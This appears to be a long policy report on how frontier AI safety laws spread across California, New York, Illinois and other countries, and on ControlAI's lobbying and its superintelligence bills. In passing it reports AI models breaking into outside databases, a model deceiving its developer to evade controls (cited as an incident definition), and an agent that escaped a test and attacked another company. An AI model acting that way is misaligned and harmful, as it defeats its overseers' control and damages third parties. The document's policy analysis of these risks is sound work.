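Illinois legislators began with closer copies of California's SB 53. The Illinois General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026) used the same title, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and changed CalCompute to "ILCompute". The House sent it to the Rules Committee in February. Another Illinois bill repeated California's legislative findings almost word for word.

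The bill that passed, SB 315, is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It combines California's framework duties and whistleblower section with New York's 72-hour deadline, fines, fees and ownership statement. Like New York's act, it sets a fine for running a "large frontier model" without filing the ownership statement but does not define that term.

Illinois's main addition is a yearly outside audit. The developer must hire an auditor in which it has no financial interest, give it unredacted documents, and pay it without regard to the result. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the framework and transparency duties. Within 30 days, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

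This audit checks whether a company has kept its own promises. In *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026), Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI Project, said that a company could do everything in its framework and still release something dangerous. As a next step, he wants outside evaluators to judge whether a model is ready for release.

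Illinois's whistleblower section also shows why copied laws need checking line by line. Davis Wright Tremaine counts the anonymous reporting channel, the monthly updates to the employee and the quarterly reports to directors as improvements on California's rules, but all three are in California's SB 53. Illinois instead changed enforcement. A California court can award a successful employee legal fees and quickly order the company to stop retaliating. Once the employee shows that reporting contributed to the punishment, the company has to prove that it would have acted the same way anyway. Illinois's section has none of these provisions, though the state's general whistleblower law may supply some of them.

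CSIS describes two more bills that were still pending in June 2026. Massachusetts S. 2630 follows SB 53 closely, with the same thresholds and no compulsory audits. Michigan H.B. 4668 differs more from SB 53. It would cover developers that had spent more than $5 million on computing for one model and $100 million on their models over the previous year. It would require outside audits but let companies decide whether and how to report incidents. CSIS expects that the bill may lose its stricter parts if it advances.

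### Why the milder version spread

CSIS compared six state bills with European and voluntary rules and concluded that the most demanding bills had failed while those that mirrored industry practice had become law. It suggests that the final version of SB 53 set a standard that New York and Massachusetts then moved towards. The legislatures openly copied industry practice. SB 53 and the RAISE amendment both find that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but that a law is needed because not all of them do so consistently or fully enough.

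A less flattering account is that the industry weakened the laws. In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews reports that New York changed its bill after pressure from technology companies, although the sponsors wanted stronger rules. Hochul did not publicly explain the changes. Phillips-Robins and Singer think the Californian text probably seemed less likely to provoke the industry, and say many saw the change as a concession to it.

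These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Companies have little reason to fight a bill that requires what they already do, and CSIS itself reports that fierce opposition removed the audits from RAISE. CSIS's comparison also includes a framework that Anthropic published in 2025 as a proposal for legislators. The framework covers only the largest developers and relies mainly on disclosure. Anthropic's role resembles that of the corporate members who supplied ALEC's model bills, although Anthropic published its proposal openly and CSIS does not say that any state copied it.

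SB 1047 and the original, stricter version of the RAISE Act both passed their legislatures. Governor Newsom of California then vetoed SB 1047, and Governor Hochul of New York negotiated a new text for the RAISE Act. Both governors are Democrats, and both had to weigh complaints from an industry that is very important to their states. Advocates who take a strict bill to another state may need to worry more about the governor than about the votes in the legislature.

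Illinois is the main evidence that a stricter version of these laws can pass. Its audit clause is stricter than anything in the two laws it copied, and TechNet, an association of technology executives, objected that auditors would make subjective judgements without national standards. Yet the House passed the bill unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. But this is only one case, and the companies already had to publish frameworks under California's law, so the audit may have seemed a small further step.

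Large developers also had a reason to want the same text in every state. According to DC Journal's *AI regulatory governance in 2026*, legislators in 42 states introduced 210 bills in 2025 that could affect private AI development. OpenAI told Illinois senators that it preferred a federal law but that aligned laws in the three states could set a "de facto national direction of travel".

The Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53 and also helped shape Illinois's act. CSIS reports that lawmakers coordinated across states and that many of the same groups took part, some with the same funders. The three states therefore did not independently conclude that transparency rules are the right approach. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom's signing statement described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states.

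The frontier laws fit Gilardi's point that governments may learn what succeeds politically instead of what works. After a veto one year and a signature the next, legislators elsewhere knew which text a governor would sign. All three states that have acted so far had Democratic governors. Phillips-Robins and Singer mention a transparency bill in Republican Utah as well as the one in Michigan, but no Republican-led state has yet enacted a similar law.

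### Copying before the results

Hochul signed the RAISE Act 13 days before SB 53 took effect. SB 53 had been in force for less than three months when the amendment to the RAISE Act became law, and for about six when Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's act on 6 July 2026. California's emergency office does not have to publish its first yearly summary of incidents until 1 January 2027, the day the New York and Illinois laws take effect. New York's first report is due a year later, and Illinois's a year after that.

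*Trust but Verify* (2026), a November report by Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment, was the best account by late 2026 of how SB 53 was working. It mostly lists decisions California still has to make: which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks must be, and how officials should sort incident reports. It argues that the law's main purpose is to produce evidence for later laws, and that the state needs more capacity to check what companies tell it. Ziosi and colleagues favour the approach, and one of them has since joined the emergency office that runs the reporting system.

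Incident reports may provide less evidence than their name suggests. Ziosi and colleagues note that AI models have already exploited unknown software flaws and broken into outside databases. Under SB 53, such a break-in counts as a critical safety incident only in narrow circumstances, such as when it causes death or catastrophic damage, or when the model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. New York and Illinois copied this definition. If California's first report lists few incidents, readers will not be able to tell whether the models behaved safely or most of their misbehavior fell outside the definition.

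SB 53 and RAISE also give officials no set method for analysing incident reports or companies' summaries of internal risk, Phillips-Robins and Singer observe. They warn that without enforcement the laws could prove symbolic, like statutes that governments pass without the means to apply them.

The quality of the frameworks matters just as much, because the laws mostly require companies to follow the frameworks they wrote themselves. CSIS cites a rating by the research group SaferAI in which the best company scored 34 per cent for the maturity of its risk management. Making a weak framework compulsory may still help, since the company can no longer quietly abandon it, but the benefit will be limited.

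Copying these laws also has a different benefit from copying a seat-belt law. Victoria's seat-belt law did nothing for drivers in Britain, but a framework that a company publishes online for California is available to everyone, and a developer usually sells the same model in every state. Lawmakers estimate that the three states have about 40 per cent of the American AI market, so Dougherty and others describe their laws as a national standard in practice. Another state that passes the same text adds an attorney general who can sue, and protection if California repeals its law. Provisions that differ add more. New York's 72-hour deadline will speed up reporting by companies that could otherwise take 15 days, and Illinois's audits will cover the frameworks that the same companies apply everywhere. An advocate may therefore achieve more by adding one strong provision in a new state than by winning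 an exact copy.

The three laws are not yet evidence that this approach makes AI safer. Passing a law before the results were known was not necessarily a mistake, because the risks were growing quickly and the shared text kept the extra cost to companies low.

### Whether Congress will override the states

Preemption, which tobacco companies used to block city smoking rules, is also the main threat to these laws. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to use a budget bill to ban states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. House Republicans considered adding a similar ban to the annual defence bill that autumn but dropped the idea.

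In November 2025, President Donald Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). His executive order the next month set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened to withhold some federal funds from states whose laws his administration considered onerous, and directed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national reporting standard. A leaked draft had named SB 53 as an example of a burdensome law, but the published order did not mention it.

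An executive order cannot by itself cancel a state statute. Phillips-Robins and Singer doubt that the FCC can legally override state AI laws, and they think an act of Congress is the most likely way to override them. The threat to funding could still discourage a state that has not yet passed such a law.

In June 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would block state laws on AI development for three years and replace them with federal duties built on the same main elements. It also borrows a scheme of independent verification bodies from Virginia and Connecticut. Federal law may therefore adopt the states' text through the same bill that suspends their laws. The change might be small for companies already complying in California, but advocates would lose the chance to add stronger provisions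 one state at a time, as they did with audits in Illinois.

The states prepared for a federal law. California and New York can let a company meet their incident-reporting rules by following a federal standard that is at least as strict. Illinois offers a similar option for its whole act, but only if the federal standard also requires outside audits. These clauses help only if Congress leaves the state laws in force.

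Supporters of preemption argue that companies cannot cope with a patchwork of state rules. Londono (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, made this case in October in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI Framework*, which discusses a proposal by the Democratic senator Maria Cantwell and argues that a federal law would help only if it replaced the states' rules. The argument is weak for frontier laws, because the three states' laws are mostly the same, but it has more force for the many state bills on other uses of AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which advocates stronger rules, would accept only narrow preemption, and only in return for a strong federal system of testing and oversight (*The path for federal frontier AI governance*).

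Democrats won control of Congress in the November 2026 elections. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, Londono (2026) expects the new members to want heavier regulation and the president to veto it, and hopes this will produce a light federal law. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks the result could bring a federal standard but will not end the differences between states. A bill to override the state laws would need the approval of both a Democratic Congress and a president who opposes strict rules, so the three laws will probably still be in force when California publishes its first incident report.

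Two of the three states have themselves preempted local rules on frontier AI. California cancelled any city or county rule on catastrophic AI risk adopted since the start of 2025, and Illinois reserved the regulation of frontier models to the state. AI safety campaigners in those two states therefore cannot start with city councils the way American tobacco campaigners did.

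## AI safety laws and campaigns across national borders

National governments have copied one another's AI laws more loosely than American states have copied each other's, often keeping the European Union's categories but not its bans or penalties. Campaigners have also started using their methods abroad. ControlAI, a non-profit that wants a worldwide ban on superintelligent AI, has found it easy to get meetings with lawmakers in new countries but harder to win their public support. By autumn 2026 it had not got a law through any parliament.

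### The Brussels effect

In 2012 Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's power to set rules for the rest of the world without any other government's agreement. Bradford gives five conditions for it:

- the market is too valuable for companies to abandon;
- the regulator has the staff and powers to enforce its rules;
- it chooses stricter rules than other governments do;
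- companies cannot escape the rules by moving, because the rules apply wherever the customer is;
- following one standard everywhere costs less than making a separate version for each market.

Two of Apple's decisions illustrate the last condition. EU law requires phones sold there to have a common type of charging port, and in 2023 Apple changed the port on new iPhones worldwide because it made little sense to build two versions of a phone. EU law also required Apple to allow rival app stores, which it at first did only in the EU because software is easy to vary by country.

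Companies that apply EU rules worldwide can lead their own governments to copy those rules. A company that already meets the EU's standard may ask its government to impose it on competitors, as carmakers had reason to do after California tightened its emissions rules. Governments also have their own reasons to copy. Brazil's 2018 data protection law closely follows the EU's, and the EU lets Europeans' personal data flow freely to countries whose protection it considers adequate. The EU's AI Act offers other countries no comparable reward for copying it.

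### Whether companies will follow the AI Act everywhere

The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, bans a few uses of AI, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit decisions. It also regulates general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Developers of the most powerful ones must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A voluntary code of practice sets out how to do this.

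*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, by Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), describes two opposing views on whether companies will apply the EU's AI rules outside Europe. Christoph argues that they have little reason to. When the EU tightened its data protection rules, companies rebuilt their data systems, and running a weaker system alongside the new one made no economic sense. With AI, a company can sell the same model everywhere and vary only the paperwork, giving European customers full risk documentation and others the legal minimum. The expensive part is building the model, which the company does only once. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where EU rules might eventually require changes to the model itself.

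Iradukunda treats that exception as the main case. The safety measures in the EU's code apply to the model, not to the products built on it, and customising a model for each market would be expensive. Companies that signed the code would therefore follow it everywhere.

Most of the leading Western developers signed the EU code in 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. But a company's worldwide safety practices are weak evidence of the EU's influence, because Anthropic and OpenAI published safety frameworks in 2023, well before the code existed, and California has required such frameworks since January 2026. CSIS cites Oxford researchers who found that company frameworks and the EU code closely agree, but they would also agree if the code's drafters had started from existing practice.

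Companies can also keep a product out of Europe for a while. In 2024 Meta withheld its models that handle both images and text from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. That decision suggests a developer can do without part of the European market, even though the market is large.

### What South Korea, Brazil and Canada took

South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Like the EU's law, it puts extra duties on companies when AI is used for sensitive purposes such as medical care, hiring and loans. Companies must tell people when they are using generative AI, and large foreign providers must appoint a representative in the country.

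The Korean act has no list of banned uses. Its highest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, whereas the EU can fine a company up to 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover for a banned use. The Korean government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Much of the act promotes the AI industry, for example by supporting research and data centres. Developers of the most powerful systems, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, must assess and reduce risks. President Biden's executive order and California's law use the same threshold, while the EU's is 10²⁵.

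Brazil's Senate passed a bill in December 2024 that stays closer to the European original. It bans some uses of AI, regulates high-risk uses and sets fines of up to 50 million reais or 2 per cent of revenue. It also requires companies to pay creators whose work they use to train AI, whereas EU law lets most rights holders refuse such use but does not entitle them to payment. The bill then went to the lower house, which did not vote on it in 2025.

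Canada proposed a law on "high-impact" AI systems in 2022, and officials said they wanted it to fit with the EU's approach. The bill lapsed when the prime minister suspended Parliament in January 2025, and the next government did not bring it back in that form. Japan took a different approach, passing an AI act without penalties in May 2025.

Governments that borrowed from the EU's AI Act could not have been learning from its results, because there were none yet. South Korea, for example, passed its act before any of the EU's duties applied. These governments were more likely emulating the EU, perhaps partly to make trade easier. Some copied selectively, keeping the EU's way of sorting AI by risk, which was easy to adopt, while reducing the penalties that would have worried their own companies. This reference defines a stall as a law passed without some of its main provisions. South Korea's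 act, which left out the EU's bans and large fines, is a stall if those count as main provisions. A Korean official could reply that the country wanted a different law and took only the useful parts.

### What the EU's delays signal

The EU has since postponed the part of the law that others borrowed most. In July 2026 the National Law Review reported that an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, had come into force, moving the duties for high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027 and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. The technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready.

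South Korea's rules on sensitive uses took effect almost two years before similar EU rules are due to. Brazilian legislators who want to see what such duties cost or prevent will have to look at South Korea or wait for the EU rules. The EU's delay also helps opponents of such duties in other countries, who can ask why their country should accept them before the EU does.

Anton Leicht, whose critique Schwab and colleagues report, goes further. He argues that the act has faltered, that enforcing it against frontier developers is politically fragile, and that the conditions under which EU technology rules once spread, with few people paying attention, no longer exist. He concludes that countries without frontier developers should regulate how people use AI rather than try to constrain the companies that build it.

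The postponement is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it may seem, because it delayed only the regulation of uses, which is the part Leicht thinks is achievable. The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of turnover.

### Twenty countries with similar subjects and different rules

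Schwab and colleagues examined the rules of twenty "AI middle powers", meaning places that have no frontier developer but influence how companies sell and use AI. The EU is one of the twenty. They read the primary texts in force or proposed by 30 July 2026 and recorded each provision on assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibiting dangerous systems or uses, and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded where a country had no provision, which most diffusion studies do not do.

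Sixteen of the twenty had provisions on at least three of the four subjects, and eleven covered all four, but only five had more than one provision on each. Only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law, and the rest were in guidance, strategies and proposals. Outside the EU, none of the twenty legally required a developer to test its model.

Much of the binding law was not about advanced AI. Three quarters of the binding texts did not define general-purpose AI, and four in five of the responsible bodies had received their mandates before such models existed. A bank regulator, for example, may receive reports of AI failures because it already receives reports of other failures. The prohibitions covered uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities. Officials can enforce a ban on a use only after somebody has misused the system, which may be too late for a very dangerous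 model.

These percentages give each provision equal weight, so a vague sentence counts as much as a strict duty. The paper is also a draft, but its main pattern fits what happened in South Korea and Brazil, where lawmakers copied the subjects of foreign laws more than their legal force. Soft rules can be a deliberate first step, and Schwab and colleagues think that countries could close many of the gaps without waiting for an international agreement on which capabilities to prohibit.

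National AI strategies also agree more on general aims than on specific commitments. Faveri and Bhasin (2026) compared 74 strategies in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*. Support for AI research appeared in 71 and ethical AI in 68, but the strategies differed over human rights and public involvement in decisions. Even EU members departed from the EU's strategy on principles such as diversity and inclusion, though they agreed with it on regulation and the economy. EU members have more reason than other countries to follow that strategy, so there is even less reason to expect close copies elsewhere. Faveri and Bhasin also note that countries can arrive at similar policies by coincidence or by responding separately to the same events, which is Galton's problem again.

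### The same people on both sides of the Atlantic

CSIS compared American state bills with the EU's rules and found four duties in all of them: write a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and reduce them. It doubts that the EU exported these duties through the Brussels effect, and argues instead that the American and European rules developed together between autumn 2023 and 2025, because the same experts, companies and civil society groups worked on both.

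Some of the same people were involved in AI policy in both California and the EU. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, publicly supported California's SB 1047. Soon after the governor vetoed the bill, Bengio became chair of the EU code's working group on technical ways to reduce risk. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was vice-chair of the code's transparency group and co-wrote the expert report that led to California's SB 53. Many of the same civil society groups also took part in both processes. So few companies build frontier models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta commented on nearly everything.

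The timing also counts against a purely European origin. Biden issued the executive order that set the 10²⁶ threshold in October 2023, while EU negotiators were still working on their chapter about the most powerful models. CSIS reports that the order became a benchmark for them. They chose a threshold ten times lower, which covers more models. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that three models were above 10²⁶ operations and about fifteen more were between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, though both counts may be low because companies disclose so little.

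CSIS's account explains frontier rules better than the Brussels effect does, and South Korea's use of the American threshold supports it. The Brussels effect better explains rules on high-risk uses, since European categories are recognisable in the Korean and Brazilian texts. CSIS notes that people from poorer countries were conspicuously absent, so its account cannot easily explain what governments there adopt.

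Laws differed even where legislatures drew on the same experts. Bengio supported SB 1047, but EU legislators never considered a shutdown duty like the one in that bill. Experts told CSIS that even committed European supporters of AI safety would have found SB 1047 too burdensome. The EU's rules are broader in other ways, covering large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights, which the state laws leave out. The shared experts seem to have offered legislatures the same options, from which each chose according to its own politics.

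Advocates therefore count some of the same people several times when they cite the EU, California, New York and the companies' own frameworks as separate endorsements of the same approach.

### ControlAI's method in Britain

ControlAI exports a campaign method. Its founders believe that superintelligent AI, meaning AI more powerful than any company or country, could cause human extinction, and that lawmakers have not acted because nobody has told them so plainly. The group works in steps:

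1. Email lawmakers, without an introduction.
2. Brief those who agree to meet.
3. Ask each one at the end to support a public statement.
4. Ask supporters to speak or write about the danger.
5. Help them to propose debates, amendments and bills.

In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour compare the approach to a sales funnel. Staff can count how many people pass from one step to the next, so even a recent graduate can try to improve the numbers. For this reason, the three expect the approach to work in other countries, whereas a bestselling book or a famous scientist's appeal is hard to repeat.

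The main evaluation is a forum post by lgonza and a co-author. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded and that works with ControlAI. ControlAI also gave them figures and commented on their draft. They disclose the conflict of interest. Their account is detailed, but nobody independent has checked it.

ControlAI started in Britain in December 2024 with no parliamentary contacts. By 5 May 2026, with about three staff working on the campaign, it had held more than 160 meetings and had 125 signatories, 93 of them at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Among politicians who did not already support the campaign, about 48.5 per cent signed after a briefing. At that rate 160 meetings would have produced some 78 signatures, so perhaps a third of the signatories signed by email or had decided before they met anyone.

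Lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI's campaign with eight others. Zero Hour, which wants a law on climate and nature, took about five and a half years to win the support of 246 parliamentarians, or roughly 45 a year. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on EU membership, won the support of 87 MPs in a year but started with well-connected leaders and a sympathetic press. ControlAI recruited about 94 parliamentarians a year on a subject few politicians had heard of.

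Signing a campaign statement is politically riskier for politicians in some campaigns than in others. ControlAI's British statement asks the government to deliver "on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". Labour had made that promise in its 2024 manifesto, so a Labour MP who signed was asking for party policy, and an opposition MP who signed was criticising the government for breaking its word. The campaign tied a new fear to an existing local commitment, much as Acharya advises. Its success rate is therefore a poor guide to how a similar campaign would do in countries where no government has made such a promise.

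Lawmakers who accept a meeting are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the email, so the 48.5 per cent figure cannot be used to predict what would happen if ControlAI briefed everyone. Hjort and colleagues avoided this problem in Brazil by inviting mayors at random, and a campaign that emails hundreds of politicians could do the same.

### The same method in Canada, the United States and Germany

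In March 2026 Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's chief executive, wrote that early results in three more countries showed that "our playbook can be replicated across borders" (Andrea, 2026). ControlAI's requests have differed between countries.

| Country | What ControlAI asks lawmakers to support | Briefings | Public supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Binding rules on the most powerful AI; since September 2026 also a ban on superintelligence | Over 160 meetings by May 2026 | Over 125 |
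| Canada | Negotiating an international ban | About 100 lawmakers by May 2026 | Over 30 |
| United States | A worldwide ban | 18 members of Congress and over 90 congressional offices by May 2026 | No published count |
| Germany | Negotiating an international ban | No separate count | One named on the campaign page |

The latest total, in ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*, is more than 400 lawmakers briefed in the four countries.

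The most successful copy of the campaign is in Canada. One employee with no previous policy experience briefed 89 lawmakers in about six months. According to Miotti and colleagues, the briefings led to several parliamentary hearings on the risks of AI. Of the eight witnesses they list, three worked for ControlAI, and the others included well-known critics of the race to build superintelligence, such as Max Tegmark. Hearings put the subject on the official record, but a committee that hears mainly from one side has not yet tested the argument.

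The Canadian version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* calls on Canada to negotiate a "trust but verify" system to prohibit superintelligence, a much larger request than the British one. It lists twelve individual supporters, including Liberals, Conservatives and senators, and Martin Champoux, who signed for all the Bloc Québécois MPs. The Bloc won 22 seats in the 2025 election, so ControlAI's figure of more than 30 supporters probably includes the whole party. About two thirds of the Canadian support may therefore come from one party's decision. Twelve individual signatures from about 100 lawmakers is far below the British rate, although the Canadian campaign is newer and the two counts may come from different months.

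Little more than one full-time employee did the work in the United States. ControlAI also says that constituents have used its tools to send over 195,000 messages asking elected officials to support a ban. It tells American lawmakers that it does not support measures such as a pause on building data centres, because these would not address the risk of extinction. This position separates it from other critics of AI, some of whom might have been allies.

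A campaign can make mistakes when it reuses its own text in another country, as ControlAI did in Germany. The German version of its *Campaign Statement* reused the Canadian wording and told German politicians that "Canada should negotiate" a ban. It also invited members of the House of Lords to sign and offered them a draft bill that ControlAI had presented to Number 10 Downing Street. A German legislator who read it would have had good reason to think the campaign was meant for another country. The page named one supporter, Matthias David Mieves.

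The British campaign's success in getting meetings with lawmakers has carried over to other countries more easily than its success in winning their public support. Lawmakers in Ottawa and Washington will often give half an hour to a polite stranger with a serious subject. Their public support seems to depend on what they are asked to endorse and whether colleagues have gone first. Miotti and colleagues still want to match the British effort in every other G7 country. They estimate about a 10 per cent chance of securing an international ban with $50 million a year and about 30 per cent with $500 million, but both figures are guesses.

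They argue that the issue should unite people because almost nobody wants to risk extinction. But lawmakers who agree on that can still disagree about how likely extinction is, or about what their country would lose by stopping first. Companies also oppose limits on their products. lgonza and the co-author counted at least 530 meetings between British ministers and the AI industry and its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. The two figures reflect different strategies, since ControlAI had concentrated on backbenchers, but in Britain ministers largely decide which bills get parliamentary time.

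### From signatures to bills

Signatures from MPs can lead to a law. The Big Ask, a campaign that Friends of the Earth launched in 2005, persuaded 412 MPs, 64 per cent of the Commons, to sign a motion for a climate change law. The government announced its own bill 18 months after the launch, and Parliament passed it in 2008. ControlAI has the support of about 7 per cent of MPs. More support than that does not guarantee a law. Zero Hour had the backing of 192 MPs, but its bill stalled in January 2025 when the Commons voted to adjourn the debate.

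ControlAI's first attempt at legislation was an amendment to a government bill on cyber security. The Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled it on 18 March 2026. The amendment would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened lives, national security or essential services. ControlAI helped draft it, and eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. Lord Nugent had also used an amendment to a government bill for seat belts, but he already had a majority in both houses. The Commons had not considered Sobel's amendment by early May.

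On 8 September Sobel introduced a separate measure, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI wrote. *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, reports that ControlAI is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans, so this may become a model bill. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the published draft, defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage national security by overpowering or evading the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. Since no such system exists, most of the draft concerns the steps towards one:

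- Developing superintelligence, or recklessly risking it, would be a crime with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. Companies could face fines of £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever was greater.
- Letting AI systems carry out AI research with little human direction would also be a crime.
- Developers would have to avoid materially improving their models at cyberattacks, manipulation, acquiring money and making weapons.
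- Ministers could order inspections and suspend work.
- The government would have to seek an international treaty and hold a ministerial meeting on the subject twice a year.

This draft is much stricter than any frontier AI law in force. It would prohibit some of the work that leading companies now do, whereas a British copy of California's law would mostly require them to describe their precautions. The draft would apply only to activity in the United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters but few other frontier developers train models. Its effect elsewhere would depend on the treaty.

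The draft also needs line-by-line checking, which copied laws often lack. Its penalty for ignoring the required precautions cites section 13(7), which requires the minister to review an assessment, instead of section 13(9), which contains the offence. Anyone who translates the bill for another parliament should correct this first.

More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an agreement (Stan 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). By May, 93 MPs and peers had signed the milder statement, so the stronger request kept much of that support, assuming that many of the same people signed both. In a House of Lords debate in January, a peer called for much the same ban and treaty, according to Westminster Brief's record.

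The UK government refused to back a ban on superintelligent AI, though ministers were exploring narrower action on national security risks (Figueiredo, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). It had been cautious since at least January, when it told the Lords that people still disagreed about what superintelligence is and whether anyone can achieve it (Westminster Brief, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). The bill's second reading, the first full debate on a bill, was due on 13 November. Sobel had introduced it under a procedure that gives a backbencher ten minutes to make a case but no right to government time, and such bills very rarely become law. Sobel argued in PoliticsHome that the bill would still force the government to confront the danger. Backbench bills on seat belts failed for years before Parliament acted, so this bill's failure would not rule out a later law.

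Public backing for the original statement seems to have levelled off. ControlAI had 125 signatories in early May, and at the end of July Ahmed (2026) still put the number at more than 125 in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* This may be because the staff turned from collecting signatures to preparing the bill.

Two related bills appeared in the United States. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, which followed Sobel's by 15 days, would permanently ban superintelligence and create a federal department for AI, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Global News' *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* adds that offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years, as they can for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. ControlAI had asked Americans to lobby for such a ban. Pinsent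 Masons mentions ControlAI's work abroad alongside Sanders's plan, but does not say that ControlAI helped write his bill. The law firm thought the bill had little chance in a Republican Congress. Democrats won the November elections but do not take over until January 2027, and President Trump could still veto such a bill.

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in some emergencies. A month earlier, CSIS had concluded that the kill switch had lost support, because every state after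 California's vetoed bill had left it out.

There is no good evidence that ControlAI was behind the Kill Switch Act. Ahmed mentions the act beside the group's American work without claiming a connection. Lieu had signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI before ControlAI began its briefings, and lgonza and the co-author say he was then the only sitting legislator in the world who had. The act resembles Sobel's March amendment, which also provided for emergency shutdowns, but legislators in two countries could easily have had that idea independently. In the same month as the act, OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had escaped a test and attacked another company.

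Both American bills will lapse if Congress has not passed them when its term ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to introduce them again.

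## What predicts whether an AI safety measure spreads

By early December 2026 three American states had passed laws requiring large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, but no country had banned superintelligence. Research on other laws suggests that an AI safety measure is more likely to spread if:

- it adds little to developers' costs;
- the first place to adopt it is a large market;
- the same party governs the places that adopt it;
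- it has a local sponsor and enough staff to work on it;
- a public incident draws attention to the problem;
- no higher level of government blocks it.

Each claim fits part of the AI record, but the record is short and several of these conditions often occur together, so it is hard to tell which matter.

### Low cost and a large first market

The claim about cost rests mainly on CSIS's finding that the most demanding state bills failed while those close to industry practice became law. Illinois's law fits this pattern. Davis Wright Tremaine finds the same core template in all three states' laws, so a company that already complied in California had little more to do in Illinois.

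Illinois's requirement for a yearly outside audit is the main counterexample. California and New York law have no equivalent, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). Trade groups including NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress opposed the requirement because certified auditors and agreed standards did not yet exist. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) answers that the duty is modest, since auditors only check whether a company has followed its own framework, and that companies have until 2028 to prepare.

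If the audit was cheap, the Illinois case supports the claim after all. But if observers wait until a measure has passed to decide that it was cheap, no result can count against the claim. A fair test requires estimating the cost before legislators vote.

The claim about market size comes from Bradford's work on the Brussels effect and from research on American states. *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?* (Mallinson and Jansa, 2025) cites studies in which California and New York tend to start waves of adoption, while states such as Texas and Massachusetts lead their own regions. New York's decision to replace its own AI law with one based on California's supports the claim.

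Colorado, a much smaller state than California, passed a law against discrimination by AI systems in 2024. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) noted in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that other states were debating similar legislation. Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had repealed its rules by July 2026. Colorado's size might explain the repeal, but so might the cost of the law, which covered businesses that use AI as well as those that develop it.

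The EU's experience is evidence against market size as a predictor of whether a measure spreads. Its market is far larger than California's, yet other countries copied its AI categories without its bans or large fines. Passing a law first in a large market may do more to make companies comply with it everywhere than to make other legislatures copy it.

### Party, sponsors and staff

In the United States, party control has become the best predictor of where a law spreads. California, New York and Illinois all had Democratic governors when they passed their frontier AI laws, but three adoptions are weak evidence that party matters for these laws. In mid-2026, 24 of the 50 governors were Democrats, so three states chosen at random would all have Democratic governors about one time in ten (24/50 × 23/49 × 22/48 = 0.103).

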